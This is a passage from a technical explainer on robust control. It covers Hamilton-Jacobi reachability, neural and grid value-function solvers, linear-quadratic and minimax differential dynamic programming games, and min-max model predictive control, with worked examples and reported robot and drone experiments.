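The definition of a *viscosity solution* determines which kinks are allowed. For this equation, any smooth curve that touches W from above must have a slope of at most 1 in magnitude at the point of contact, and any smooth curve that touches it from below must have a slope of at least 1 in magnitude there. The true W passes because curves touching its peak from above have slopes between −1 and 1, and no smooth curve can touch the peak from below. The zigzag fails because a flat line, with slope 0, touches its central valley from below. The name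 comes from another way to select the right solution, which is to add a small smoothing term to the equation, similar to the viscosity of a fluid, and let it shrink to zero. Fisac and colleagues recall that the value of the safety game is the unique viscosity solution of its equation.

### Reaching a target without failing

A drone may also have to reach a landing pad, and staying in the air for ever would then count as failure to do the job. Let h be a function of the state that is zero or more exactly on the target. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the *reach-avoid* equation for this task. With the controller as the maximising player, it becomes

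V(x) = min { g(x), max { h(x), max over u of [ min over d in D of V(f(x, u, d)) ] } }

The controller can either accept the current target value h(x) or continue. In both cases, the outer minimum with g(x) prevents a path through the failure set from counting as a success. The iteration starts from V₀ = min{g, h}.

In the scalar system, let the target be |x| ≤ 0.5. The states that can reach it within k steps, whatever the disturbance, again form an interval. Its half-width follows the same update as before but starts at 0.5, then grows to 0.87, 1.11, 1.27, 1.38 and on towards 1.6, the same limit to which the safe interval shrank. The two limiting sets differ only at the endpoints ±1.6, where the worst disturbance can hold the system in place forever, so it stays safe but never reaches the target. If the target were |x| ≤ 0.1, no action could guarantee landing in it from outside, because the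 last disturbance can move the state by 0.2.

### Grids, and how quickly they grow

Few systems have a formula for V, so a solver usually stores values of V on a grid of states. For the discrete-time equation, it tries actions and disturbances at each grid point, estimates V at the resulting state from nearby points, and repeats until the values converge. For the continuous-time equation, it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring points and steps backwards from the final time.

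Solving the game exactly is easy in two dimensions. Oh and colleagues solved the Isaacs equation on a grid for a pendulum that balances upright and fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. They used the result to judge other methods, including a safe set that they derived by hand. An energy calculation shows that a pendulum passing through the upright position at up to about 3.0 radians per second can still stop in time under full control and the worst disturbance, but the hand-derived set includes only speeds up to about 0.98 at that position.

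The grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 50 points per dimension, it needs 2,500 values in two dimensions, 125,000 in three and 312.5 million in five. At four bytes per value, the five-dimensional grid takes 1.25 gigabytes. A drone model commonly has twelve dimensions, for position, orientation and their rates of change, and would need about 2.4 × 10²⁰ values, or nearly a billion terabytes.

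Faster hardware helps only within this limit. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) present a grid solver for graphics processors that solves a standard collision game between two aircraft in 9 milliseconds. The game has three dimensions, two for the aircraft's relative position and one for their relative heading, and the grid has 51 points in each. Earlier robots typically relied on a solution that took minutes or hours to compute in advance and went out of date if the wind or the obstacles changed. This solver can recompute the solution while the robot moves.

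In four dimensions, the same solver takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per dimension and 0.22 seconds with 51. The finer grid has about seven times as many points but takes more than thirteen times as long, partly because it also requires shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen put the limit for real-time use at four dimensions and write that they "only move the constants". For computation done in advance, *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at fewer than six dimensions, though it also uses a dynamic-programming solution of a six-dimensional game as a benchmark.

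Grid solutions also contain errors. In the four-dimensional game, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was at first about 7% smaller than that of an established solver. The two programs treated the edges of the grid differently and added different amounts of artificial smoothing. When these settings were matched, the difference fell below 1%. Feng and colleagues tested another grid solver on a four-dimensional game in which a vehicle avoids a person. In 1,569 of 20,000 simulated runs, the vehicle started from a state the solver had labelled safe, followed the solver's own policy, and still collided. This happened 206 times with their neural method.

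### Splitting the state

Some large problems split into smaller independent ones that can be solved separately. If a system consists of two copies of the scalar system, each with its own control and disturbance, and fails when either copy fails, its value is the smaller of the two separate values. Its safe set is a square with a half-width of 1.6, and two grids of 50 points replace one grid of 2,500. With 50 points per dimension, a twelve-dimensional system that splits into six independent two-dimensional subsystems needs only 15,000 values.

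The shortcut fails if both copies share one control. When one state is at 1.6 and the other at −1.6, the first needs u = −1 and the second needs u = 1. Each state is safe on its own, but no single action keeps both safe, so combining the separate answers would label an unsafe state safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *ConDR* that exact methods scale to high dimensions only when the dynamics break into self-contained subsystems. A walking robot is hard to divide this way because all its joints affect its balance.

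### Neural networks in place of the grid

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training doesn't require a table of correct values. At randomly chosen states and times, the training program computes the network's slopes, substitutes them into the continuous-time equation and measures how far the result is from zero. It then adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the *residual*. Memory no longer grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a small average residual doesn't guarantee that the boundary of the safe set is in the right place.

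MADR gives the network a second source of training data. It uses a form of *predictive control*, which searches for a good sequence of inputs over a limited time ahead. Searching for the best controls and the worst disturbances at once is difficult, so Teoh and colleagues separate the two searches:

1. From a randomly chosen state, the program tries 100 control sequences while the disturbance follows the network's current idea of the worst case. It keeps the best sequence, samples new ones around it, and does this ten times over.
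2. It also runs the search with the roles reversed, looking for the most damaging disturbance sequence against the network's current control policy.
3. The smallest margin on the best run found in each search becomes a target value for the network at the starting state. Training reduces the distance to these targets along with the residual.

The opponent in each search improves as the network improves, and the program periodically regenerates the targets. These targets are still estimates, because an opponent that follows an inaccurate network may miss the worst disturbance.

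In the first test, a simulated drone with a 13-dimensional state had to avoid a pillar at high speed while wind pushed and twisted it. MADR kept the drone safe in 98.9% of 100,000 trajectories, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, which trains a controller and an adversary by reinforcement learning. Training took 4.2 hours on one graphics card.

In the second test, one wheeled robot chased another. Each robot had three state variables and a constant speed, so the game had six dimensions. Dynamic programming supplied a reference solution. The table gives the share of states in a test region that each method labelled unsafe, and the overlap score that Teoh and colleagues report, where 1 means a perfect match.

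| Method | States labelled unsafe | Reported overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 7.51% | 1.000 |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 |

The overlap scores make the weaker methods look better than they are. The scores are consistent with the percentages only if they compare the safe regions, which cover more than 90% of the space for every method. The unsafe percentages alone imply that DeepReach missed at least 39% of the truly unsafe states and ISAACS at least 95%. MADR's unsafe region is slightly larger than the reference, which is less dangerous than being too small.

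Teoh and colleagues also had the policies play each other from 100 states just inside the reference solution's safe set. The dynamic-programming pursuer caught the MADR evader in 17% of games, compared with 71% for DeepReach and 60% for ISAACS. The dynamic-programming evader was caught in 10% of these games, although every starting state was supposedly safe, so even the reference solution is imperfect near the boundary.

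The largest test was a chase between two drones with ten state variables each. The MADR evader lost at most 7% of its games against any of the four pursuers, while an evader that used predictive control alone lost between 21% and 29%. The team then flew real drones with the learned policies. One of them dodged a humanoid robot that a person controlled remotely, though the robot's knee occasionally hit it. These results are strong for 13 and 20 dimensions, but they are success rates on sampled games, and Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds and formal guarantees to future work.

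Later solvers are designed to make training more stable. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) concentrates training on states visited in simulated play. Its solver often has lower error than one guided by predictive control while matching its safety. Lee and colleagues solve one time slice at a time, backwards from the end, in a way that makes each slice a contraction without a discount factor. They test this on problems with up to 40 dimensions, but none of these include a disturbance.

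Feng and colleagues reach 80 dimensions by returning to the discrete-time equation. Their method needs no gradients during training. It tries both ends of each input's range and compares the values of the resulting states. The tests in 40 and 80 dimensions again have no disturbance, and the largest two-player game has ten dimensions. In that game, the evader used predictive control. Two learned pursuers caught it in 88% of runs, while pursuers that also used predictive control caught it in 36%.

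When the time step is long, using only the ends of each range lowers the margin the controller can guarantee. In the scalar system at x = 0, the best action is 0, which guarantees a margin of 2.8, while a controller restricted to −1 and 1 can guarantee only 1.8. Feng and colleagues prove that, for systems without a disturbance, this loss vanishes as the time step shrinks.

Givens and colleagues address the most dangerous error, labelling an unsafe state safe. DeepReach penalises values that are too high and too low equally, so it can err in either direction. Their method, ConDR, trains the network to make V fall slightly faster than the equation requires as the time remaining increases, by ε per unit of time. They prove that the exact solution of this altered problem is never above the true V, and is at most ε times the time remaining below it. That solution can therefore mislabel a safe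 state as unsafe, but not the reverse. In tests with 3 to 13 dimensions, ConDR mislabelled fewer unsafe states than DeepReach or MADR and had fewer collisions.

A trained network only approximates that exact solution, so the proof does not cover it directly. Givens and colleagues show how to correct for the difference. If the residual never exceeds some δ, then treating every state with a value of at most δ times the horizon as unsafe captures all the truly unsafe states. But the bound has to hold at every state and time, and testing finitely many points can only estimate δ.

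## Linear-quadratic games and the trajectory planners built on them

Grid solvers can handle only a handful of dimensions, but linear-quadratic games can be solved in many more. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the value function is also quadratic, so a solver only has to find its coefficients. For a drone with twelve state variables, that means computing 78 numbers instead of the 2.4 × 10²⁰ on a grid. Few machines are linear, but most are nearly linear close to a known trajectory. Planners for nonlinear systems therefore solve a linear-quadratic game around their current plan, use the solution to improve the plan, and repeat.

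### A price in place of a limit

Take the system

x_next = x + u + d

and let each step cost

x² + u² − γ²d²

The controller minimises the total over all future steps, which favours keeping the state near zero with little control, while the disturbance maximises the same total. No set D limits the size of the disturbance, but a push of size d subtracts γ²d² from the total. When γ is large, only small pushes can increase the total overall. As γ grows without limit, the best push shrinks to zero, leaving an ordinary control problem with no opponent.

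Suppose the value function has the form V(x) = Px² for some number P. The Isaacs equation for this cost is then

Px² = min over u of [ max over d of { x² + u² − γ²d² + P(x + u + d)² } ]

Let y = x + u be the state just before the push. The part of the cost that depends on d is P(y + d)² − γ²d². If P is less than γ², this is dome-shaped in d, and its top is at

d = Py / (γ² − P)

If P is greater than γ², it is bowl-shaped and has no maximum, because a larger push always earns more than it costs. Substituting the best d and then minimising over u gives

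P = 1 + P / (1 + sP), where s = 1 − 1/γ²

This is the *Riccati equation* of the game. It simplifies to P² − P − 1/s = 0, whose positive solution is

P = ½(1 + √(1 + 4/s))

Both policies are linear. The controller plays u = −(P − 1)x, which leaves y = (2 − P)x, and the formula above then gives d.

| Price γ² | P | Controller | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.618 | −0.618x | 0 |
| 10 | 1.667 | −0.667x | 0.067x |
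| 4 | 1.758 | −0.758x | 0.190x |
| 2.5 | 1.884 | −0.884x | 0.354x |
| 2.1 | 1.969 | −0.969x | 0.462x |

As the disturbance penalty γ² falls, the disturbance and the control both grow. At γ² = 2 the formula gives P = 2, which equals γ², so a solution requires γ² above 2. The formula still produces a number below that point (P = 2.303 for γ² = 1.5), but this number exceeds γ² and is not the value of the game.

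With γ² = 1.9 and no cost after the end, working backwards from the final step gives P = 1 with one step to go, 1.68 with two, and 1.94 with three. Because 1.94 is greater than γ², the game has a finite value over three steps but an infinite one over four.

With many state variables, the dynamics are x_next = Ax + Bu + Ed, the cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²dᵀd, and the value is xᵀPx, where the capital letters are matrices. If P is invertible, the Riccati equation becomes

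P = Q + Aᵀ(P⁻¹ + BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²EEᵀ)⁻¹A

The condition P < γ² becomes the requirement that γ²I − EᵀPE be positive definite, which means that the penalty on a disturbance in any direction must exceed its benefit to the adversary. Christie and Losey impose the same kind of condition on the game they use to start their planner's search. They warn that a linear-quadratic approximation can violate it even when the original nonlinear game has a solution, and they suggest adjusting the penalty weights by hand.

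### What the price guarantees

When the controller follows its policy, the Isaacs equation implies that, for every d,

x² + u² − γ²d² + P·x_next² ≤ Px²

Adding this up over N steps cancels most of the P terms and leaves

sum of (x² + u²) + P·x_N² ≤ γ² × sum of d² + P·x₀²

If the system starts at zero, the total of x² + u² is therefore at most γ² times the total of d², for every disturbance sequence. Engineers call such sums of squares *energy*. *H-infinity control* is the branch of robust control that designs for this kind of bound, and it is named after a norm that measures the largest amplification over all frequencies. *Learning-Based Nonlinear H^∞ Control via Game-Theoretic Differential Dynamic Programming* (Sun and Trafalis, 2021) states the equivalent result for nonlinear systems, with another function of the starting state in place of P·x₀².

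A steady push of 1 is the worst case for this system under the policies in the table. Under u = −kx, the state settles where the control cancels the push, at x = 1/k with u = −1. The state and control energy per step is then 1 + 1/k², and the disturbance energy is 1, so their ratio is also 1 + 1/k². For the policy designed without an adversary, k is 0.618 and the ratio is 3.62. For the γ² = 4 policy, the ratio is 2.74. The policy designed without an adversary therefore already met the bound of 4, and the γ² = 4 policy meets it with a wider margin.

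The limiting policy u = −x has a ratio of exactly 2, and no controller that acts before the push can guarantee a lower one. If the controller could observe each push d before acting, it could choose u = −(x + d) and return the state to zero. Each push would then add only d² to the cost, and the smallest ratio the controller could guarantee would fall from 2 to 1.

The first gains in robustness add little to the total cost. Starting from x = 1 with no disturbance, the ordinary policy has a total cost of 1.618. The total cost is 3% higher with the γ² = 4 policy and 24% higher with u = −x.

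None of this keeps the state within a hard limit. After a hundred steps of a unit push, the γ² = 4 inequality bounds |x| only by 15.1, although the state has settled at 1.32. The bound loosens with time because the disturbance's energy keeps growing. Because the system is linear, a push twice as large moves the state twice as far, so for any state limit there is a disturbance large enough to exceed it.

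Control limits cause a different problem. At x = 2, the γ² = 4 policy requires u = −1.52. If the actuator can deliver only −1, the inequality is no longer guaranteed. In the scalar unstable system of the previous section, no policy can save a state beyond 1.6 from the worst disturbance, but a quadratic value function rises smoothly through 1.6 and does not mark this boundary.

In a linear-quadratic game, the opponent's best push is zero at x = 0 and grows as the state moves away from there, whereas a gust with a fixed limit can hit at full strength at any time. So γ can't be read as the size of a gust, and designers usually tune it by trial.

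Sun and Trafalis scale the disturbance in a more principled way. They fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty, to the difference between the designer's equations and the measured motion. The estimate corrects the dynamics, and its standard deviation multiplies the disturbance d, so the opponent can move the state further for the same penalty where data are scarce.

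### Repeating the game along a trajectory

*Differential dynamic programming*, or DDP, dates from the 1960s and improves a whole trajectory at a time. It was originally a method for one player. Morimoto and Atkeson (2002), in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, added a disturbance that maximises the cost. The minimax version works as follows:

1. Choose a list of actions and a list of disturbances, and simulate them to get a trajectory.
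2. In the *backward pass*, start at the final step and work towards the beginning. At each step, approximate the cost from there onwards by a quadratic function of small changes δx, δu and δd in the state, action and disturbance. Solve for the two players' best changes, which have the form δu = l + K·δx and δd = m + M·δx. Substitute them to get a quadratic value function for the step before.
3. In the *forward pass*, simulate the system again with the changed inputs to get a new trajectory. Planners often apply only a fraction of the change, because the approximation is poor far from the old trajectory.
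4. Repeat until the inputs stop changing.

The constants l and m change the plan, while the gains K and M describe how each player should react if the state leaves the planned trajectory. At run time the controller applies its planned action plus K times the deviation. It discards the opponent's part of the solution because the real disturbance replaces the computed one.

This produces a feedback policy without a grid, but only near one trajectory. The backward pass computes the worst disturbance under a local quadratic model. If a large gust would carry a drone around the wrong side of a pillar, the model may contain no information about the pillar's far side.

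### Curvature conditions

The backward pass finds the best changes by setting the cost's slopes in δu and δd to zero. A point with zero slope can be a minimum, a maximum or neither, so the planner must also check that the cost curves upwards in every direction of δu and downwards in every direction of δd. In the scalar game, these curvatures are proportional to 1 + P and P − γ², so the condition on the disturbance is again P < γ².

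On a nonlinear trajectory, the check can fail at some steps and pass at others. The penalty on the disturbance curves the cost downwards in δd, but the value function at the next step may curve it upwards. Near a state where the cost rises steeply, the upward curvature can exceed the downward curvature, and then the local game has no worst disturbance.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Min-Max Differential Dynamic Programming*, describe a repair in which the planner splits each curvature matrix into its principal directions and replaces any curvature of the wrong sign with a small value of the right sign. This keeps the algorithm running but changes the game, because forcing the cost to curve downwards in δd is equivalent to increasing the penalty on the disturbance at that step. The controller then prepares for a weaker disturbance than the designer specified.

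Sun and colleagues' preferred remedy is to derive the algorithm in continuous time. Over a short interval Δt, the control and the disturbance each move the state by an amount proportional to Δt, so the value function's curvature contributes a term proportional to (Δt)². The penalties on the control and disturbance contribute terms proportional to Δt. As Δt shrinks, the value function's term becomes negligible by comparison, so the designer can give both curvatures the right sign by choosing these penalties. The value function can still grow without bound if the penalty on the disturbance is too low.

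The continuous and discrete versions reached the same solution on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright in one second, with both players applying torque. The continuous version took 4 iterations and the discrete version 11, although each continuous iteration takes longer. With a penalty weight of 0.01 on the control, the continuous version converged for disturbance weights down to 0.011. This is about where the limit should be, because the two torques add, so a disturbance with a lower penalty than the control could overpower it.

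With steps of 0.05 seconds, the discrete version needed a disturbance penalty of at least 0.31 to converge. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it diverged even at 0.53. Shorter steps should make the curvature condition easier to meet, so something other than curvature probably caused the failure. Sun and colleagues say that the effect of step length needs more study.

They also found an error of omission in an earlier minimax DDP algorithm by Morimoto, Atkeson and a colleague. When it updates the value function, it leaves out the terms that describe how the two players' inputs interact. The equations that Morimoto and Atkeson published in 2002 omit them too. In the scalar game, the update without these terms is

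P_new = 1 + P/(1 + P) + P²/(γ² − P)

For γ² = 4, starting from zero, the update without the interaction terms gives 1, 1.83, 3.20 and then 14.5, far above γ². The correct update settles at 1.758. Omitting the terms makes the opponent look much stronger than it is, and the scalar game appears to have no solution until γ² exceeds about 10.

### A walking robot and a drone

The algorithm nevertheless worked well in Morimoto and Atkeson's experiment, perhaps because they tuned the penalty on the disturbance to get the best results. They simulated a two-legged robot 40 centimetres tall, with five rigid links, ten state variables and four motors. The disturbance could apply a torque at each motor and at the ankle. The objective function penalised large motor torques and departures from a reference walk and a speed of 0.4 metres per second.

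They compared the minimax controller with ordinary DDP and with the hand-tuned controller that had supplied the reference walk. To test robustness, they added joint friction that was missing from every controller's model, at a moderate level and at a heavy level three times as large. The table gives the average squared torque, in hundredths of a squared newton-metre, and the number of steps before a fall.

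| | Hand-tuned | Ordinary DDP | Minimax DDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque cost, no added friction | 7.50 | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| Torque cost, moderate friction | 8.97 | 5.23 | 5.87 |
| Steps walked, heavy friction | 49 | 24 | More than 1,000 |

Under heavy friction, ordinary DDP fell sooner than the hand-tuned controller, while the minimax controller was still walking when the trial ended at 1,000 steps. Without added friction, ordinary DDP used less than half the torque of the hand-tuned controller, and the minimax controller used 9% more than ordinary DDP. Ordinary DDP's efficiency depended on the model being right.

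Because the minimax controller stayed upright, Morimoto and Atkeson could use data from its walks to learn a correction to the model, then plan again with the corrected model. This cut the torque cost under heavy friction from 17.1 to 11.3, so part of the robust controller's earlier torque cost came from friction missing from the model.

Sun and colleagues tested the continuous version on a real four-rotor drone, using a model with 16 state variables. The drone followed a figure of eight and a tilted circle. In one set of flights, it carried a freely swinging 100-gram weight on a string, 57 centimetres below its centre of mass, which increased its mass by 21%. In another, a large fan blew air across its path at roughly 4 metres per second. The minimax controller stayed visibly closer to the path than ordinary DDP in both conditions, but the article only plots the paths and does not report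 numerical errors.

Both experiments compare controllers under disturbances that the experimenters chose. Friction opposes motion and a fan blows steadily, so neither is optimized against the controller as the opponent's disturbance is in the game. The results are good evidence that planning against an opponent helps with ordinary model errors, but weaker evidence about the worst case.

### When the unknown is a parameter

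A penalized disturbance is an awkward way to model an unknown friction coefficient, because the coefficient has definite limits and the force it produces depends on the speed. *Robust Differential Dynamic Programming* (Gramlich, Scherer and Ebenbauer, 2022) handles such cases by limiting the disturbance with quadratic inequalities. If the coefficient lies between 0 and 0.1, for example, the model can use 0.05 and treat the effect of any difference from that value as a disturbance no larger than 0.05 times the speed.

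Limits make the inner maximisation harder, so they replace it with an upper bound. The idea is visible in a small case. Suppose the disturbance maximises (1 + d)² subject to d² ≤ 1. The answer is 4, at d = 1. Now drop the limit and maximise

(1 + d)² + λ(1 − d²)

for some fixed λ above 1. Every permitted d makes the added term zero or positive, so the new maximum can't be lower than the old one. It equals λ + λ/(λ − 1), which is 4.5 for λ = 3 and for λ = 1.5, but exactly 4 for λ = 2. The multiplier λ is a price on the disturbance, just like γ², except that the optimiser chooses it to make the bound as tight as possible.

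In the full method, the planner chooses the multipliers, the feedback gains and the quadratic value function together at each step of the backward pass. It must use the same multipliers for every state in the quadratic model, and there may be several limits, so the bound is usually looser than in this example. Gramlich and colleagues run the forward pass with the disturbance set to zero, so the plan follows the expected motion and the worst case affects it only through the backward pass.

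The computed value function is provably an upper bound on the policy's true worst-case cost if the quadratic model at each step lies on or above the true cost for every state, action and disturbance. Safety arguments need this kind of bound, but the condition is demanding. Models obtained by linearising the dynamics or by Taylor expansion generally don't satisfy it, and models that do can be so pessimistic that the resulting policy performs badly.

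Gramlich and colleagues used linearised dynamics in their test, so the theorem does not cover it. A cart had to swing a pendulum upright within 10 seconds, with two unknown friction coefficients and a random starting state. They computed one policy with each method and ran each policy in many simulations. Ordinary DDP sometimes failed to bring the pendulum upright, which raised its average cost considerably. The robust policy never failed in these runs.

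### Improving the plan by random search

All the DDP methods depend on a good local approximation, but Christie and Losey's planner, Monte Carlo linear-quadratic games, uses one only to initialize its search. It solves a linear-quadratic game once at the start of the interaction and simulates the two policies to get a list of actions for the robot and another for the human. It then improves both lists by random search on the original dynamics and cost, and continues the search at every time step as the robot moves.

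The search has two loops. The inner loop makes random changes to the human's list and keeps those that raise the robot's cost. It also keeps some changes that lower the cost, with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the drop, so that the search can leave a local peak. The outer loop then does the reverse for the robot's list.

The published algorithm evaluates each new robot list against the human response it found for the previous list, whereas a true nested search would find a new worst response for every candidate. This weakens the claim that the algorithm computes the upper value. Small changes to the plan reduce the difference, since they often change the worst response only a little. But where the worst response jumps from one side to the other, as in the lane table, the search can cycle without settling on a plan.

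Christie and Losey compared their random-search planner with two linear-quadratic methods in three simulations. In the first, points moved in a plane under the linear dynamics x_next = x + u + d with a quadratic cost, and all the methods reached similar costs, as expected. The other two were a driving task with nonlinear dynamics and a task with two robot arms and a 26-dimensional state. In both, random search reached lower costs than the linear-quadratic approximations and took less time per action. An exact solution took more than an hour for the driving task and was infeasible for the arms. The simulated people pursued their own goals with some noise and did not try to obstruct the robot, so these costs measure ordinary rather than worst-case performance.

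In a further experiment, 24 people walked around a room collecting toy bricks for a tower while a small drone circled the same space. Each person spent five minutes with the new planner and five with an iterative linear-quadratic planner. With the new planner, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and people rated it safer and more attentive. It also completed somewhat more circuits, though that difference could be due to chance.

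The method needs a fast simulator because it must simulate the trajectory again for every random change. Christie and Losey say this may take too long for fluid dynamics and for robots controlled from camera images.

### When the disturbance adds to the control

If the disturbance enters the system in the same way as the control, the planner may be able to remove the opponent from the problem. Suppose |u| ≤ ū and |d| ≤ d̄, and the dynamics depend only on the sum w = u + d. The controller can use d̄ of its strength to cancel the disturbance, which leaves ū − d̄. The planner can then solve a one-player problem, choosing w with |w| ≤ ū − d̄.

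*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses this reduction to find damaging disturbances quickly. The solver samples 500 or 1,000 random sequences of w, simulates them in parallel and scores each by its smallest safety margin. It then averages the best few sequences. The first input of the average shows which way the controller most needs to push, so the worst disturbance is a full-strength push in the opposite direction. The method needs only a simulator, not explicit equations for the dynamics.

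They checked it against a grid solution for a simulated car with three state variables and a disturbance of 0.5 radians per second in either direction. Over 100,000 states, the mean squared difference between the two methods' disturbances was 0.19, which they describe as low. But a disturbance in the wrong direction is off by 1 radian per second, which gives a squared error of 1. If the 0.19 was computed in these units, the two methods disagreed about the direction in roughly a fifth of the states.

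This may be good enough for Qiu and colleagues' purpose, which is to train robots to imitate an expert. They apply the disturbances during the expert's demonstrations so that the training data include recoveries from dangerous positions. On an unfamiliar track, a simulated racing car trained this way travelled 68 metres on average, compared with 49 and 43 metres for cars trained with two kinds of random noise. A real drone trained this way completed 9 of 12 flights through obstacles without a collision, compared with 3 of 12 for plain imitation.

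In continuous time, the reduction to a single player is exact as long as ū is at least d̄. If the value changes at a rate c per unit of input, the control can add |c|ū and the disturbance can subtract |c|d̄, which leaves |c|(ū − d̄), the same as for the single player. Qiu and colleagues extend this to discrete time by treating the value function as linear over each step. With steps of finite length, this is only an approximation and can overstate safety, so a safety guarantee needs more care.

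The reduction can fail badly, as it does for the scalar unstable system x_next = 1.5x + u + d with |u| ≤ 1. For d̄ = 0.7, the single player has |w| ≤ 0.3 and can hold any state within 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of zero, so the reduction predicts a safe half-width of 0.6. But the hand calculation in the previous section showed that the true safe set is empty, because a single disturbance can carry the state from zero to 0.7, outside the predicted range.

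The single-player problem misses this because choosing w is equivalent to choosing u after seeing d. Shorter steps reduce the advantage of seeing d first. With steps half as long, the system is roughly x_next = 1.25x + 0.5u + 0.5d. A push can then move the state by only 0.35 before the controller responds, and 0.6 is the correct half-width. For d̄ = 0.2, the reduction gives the correct half-width of 1.6 even with the original steps, but it overstates the margin at x = 0 as 3 instead of 2.8.

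The same problem arises in the linear-quadratic game. Its Riccati equation, P = 1 + P/(1 + sP), is also the equation for a single player who chooses w = u + d with a penalty of w²/s. For γ² = 4, that player's best policy is −0.569x, which equals, up to rounding, the sum of the controller's policy, −0.758x, and the disturbance's, 0.190x. But the single-player problem has a solution whenever γ² > 1, while the game in which the controller moves first has one only when γ² > 2. A planner that solves only the reduced equation must therefore check P < γ² separately.

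## Planning with hard limits: min-max predictive control

The linear-quadratic game does not enforce hard limits on the state or the action. These limits matter in practice because the best way to run a machine usually lies on or close to one of them, as Goulart, Kerrigan and Ralph point out in *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints*. *Model predictive control* writes the limits into the planning problem as constraints. At every time step, the controller does the following:

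1. It measures the current state.
2. It plans N steps ahead, subject to all the limits. The number N is the *horizon*.
3. It applies only the first action of the plan, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

The horizon moves forward with the system, so engineers also call this *receding-horizon control*. The min-max version requires the limits to hold for every disturbance sequence that D allows, and it minimises the worst-case cost. It usually also requires every plan to end in a *target set*, where the system can safely stay.

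The plan should consist of feedback rules, because a fixed list of actions is often too cautious. There are infinitely many possible rules, but for linear systems the search can be reduced exactly to a finite problem.

### Why the corners are enough

Suppose the dynamics are x_next = Ax + Bu + d, the cost is convex, and D and the limits on the state and action are all *polytopes*, which are bounded convex shapes with flat sides, such as intervals or boxes. The planner then only has to consider disturbance sequences in which every disturbance is a corner of D.

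This works because every disturbance in D is a weighted average of the corners. If d lies in [−1, 1], for example, then 0.5 is three quarters of 1 plus one quarter of −1. If the planner has found safe actions for both corners and the disturbance turns out to be 0.5, the controller can average those actions with the same weights. Because the system is linear, the resulting state is the same weighted average of the two corner states. A weighted average of points in a convex set stays in the set, so the limits still hold. Because the cost is convex, the cost of the averaged plan is at most the weighted average of the two corner costs, so it can't exceed the larger one.

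The planner can therefore replace its unknown rules with one list of actions for each corner sequence. The causality constraints of Kerrigan and Maciejowski require these lists to share actions until their disturbances differ, so that no action depends on a future disturbance. With two corners and two steps, there are four sequences: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). All four must share the first action because no disturbance has occurred yet. The two sequences that begin with −1 must share the second action, as must the two that begin with 1. This reduces the eight actions to three: one for now, one for after a disturbance of −1, and one for after a disturbance of 1.

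A disturbance set with v corners gives vᴺ sequences over N steps. The causality constraints reduce the number of separate actions from N·vᴺ to (vᴺ − 1)/(v − 1), which still grows exponentially with N. A box-shaped disturbance set in two dimensions has four corners, so a ten-step plan has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences and 349,525 separate actions.

### A single linear program

To minimise the worst cost over all the corner sequences, the planner adds a variable γ and solves

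minimise γ, subject to: the cost of every corner sequence is at most γ

If the cost is a sum of absolute values, this becomes a *linear program*, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Absolute values can be written linearly because |z| ≤ m is the same as the two linear constraints z ≤ m and −z ≤ m.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski's main contribution was a cost that suits this formulation. Disturbances keep pushing the state away from zero, so the best the controller can do is hold it in a target set around zero. An earlier cost was zero inside the target set and jumped at its edge, which is a major obstacle for standard solvers. Their cost adds the distance from the target set to a penalty for departing from a simple linear rule u = Kx. It is continuous and convex, and it guarantees that the state converges to the target set whatever the disturbance.

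More conventional cost functions give a weaker guarantee. In *Min-max model predictive control of nonlinear systems*, Raimondo, Limon and colleagues show that the standard min-max controller can guarantee only that the state ends up in some bounded region, even if the real disturbances die away. Because the controller still plans for the worst case, the state may never settle at zero. One remedy is to subtract a disturbance penalty from the cost, as in the linear-quadratic game. Another is to switch to a fixed control rule near the target.

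The current state enters the linear program in a simple way, so Kerrigan and Maciejowski can also solve it for all states in advance. The solution divides the states into regions with flat sides and gives each region a linear rule, plus a constant, for choosing the action. At run time the controller only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its rule.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski's first example is the system x_next = x + u + d with |d| ≤ 1, a state between −1.2 and 2, and a horizon of two. The solution is u = −x everywhere. It took 55 milliseconds to compute, compared with 55 seconds for an earlier method based on dynamic programming and 1.3 seconds for an improved version of that method. The second example has two state variables and also a horizon of two. Its linear program has 42 variables, and the solution has 71 regions but only seven different rules. Kerrigan and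 Maciejowski question whether the approach is practical for long horizons.

### Reacting to past disturbances

A cheaper planner considers only rules with a simple form. The obvious choice is a linear function of the state, but this makes the planning problem hard. Take x_next = x + u + d again, starting from 0 with no initial action, and let the next two actions be u₁ = −k₁x₁ and u₂ = −k₂x₂. After three steps the state is

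x₃ = (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)d₀ + (1 − k₂)d₁ + d₂

The planner has to choose both gains, and the first term contains their product. Products like this generally make the set of safe gains non-convex, so a solver can get stuck at a poor solution.

*Affine disturbance feedback* avoids the products by making each action depend on past disturbances instead of states. The action at step i is

u_i = v_i + M_i0·d₀ + M_i1·d₁ + … + M_i,i−1·d_(i−1)

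Here v_i is the planned action and the M terms are the planned reactions. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant.) The controller doesn't need a sensor for the disturbances, because it can work out each one afterwards as the difference between the measured state and the predicted one. With the planned actions set to zero, the same three steps now lead to

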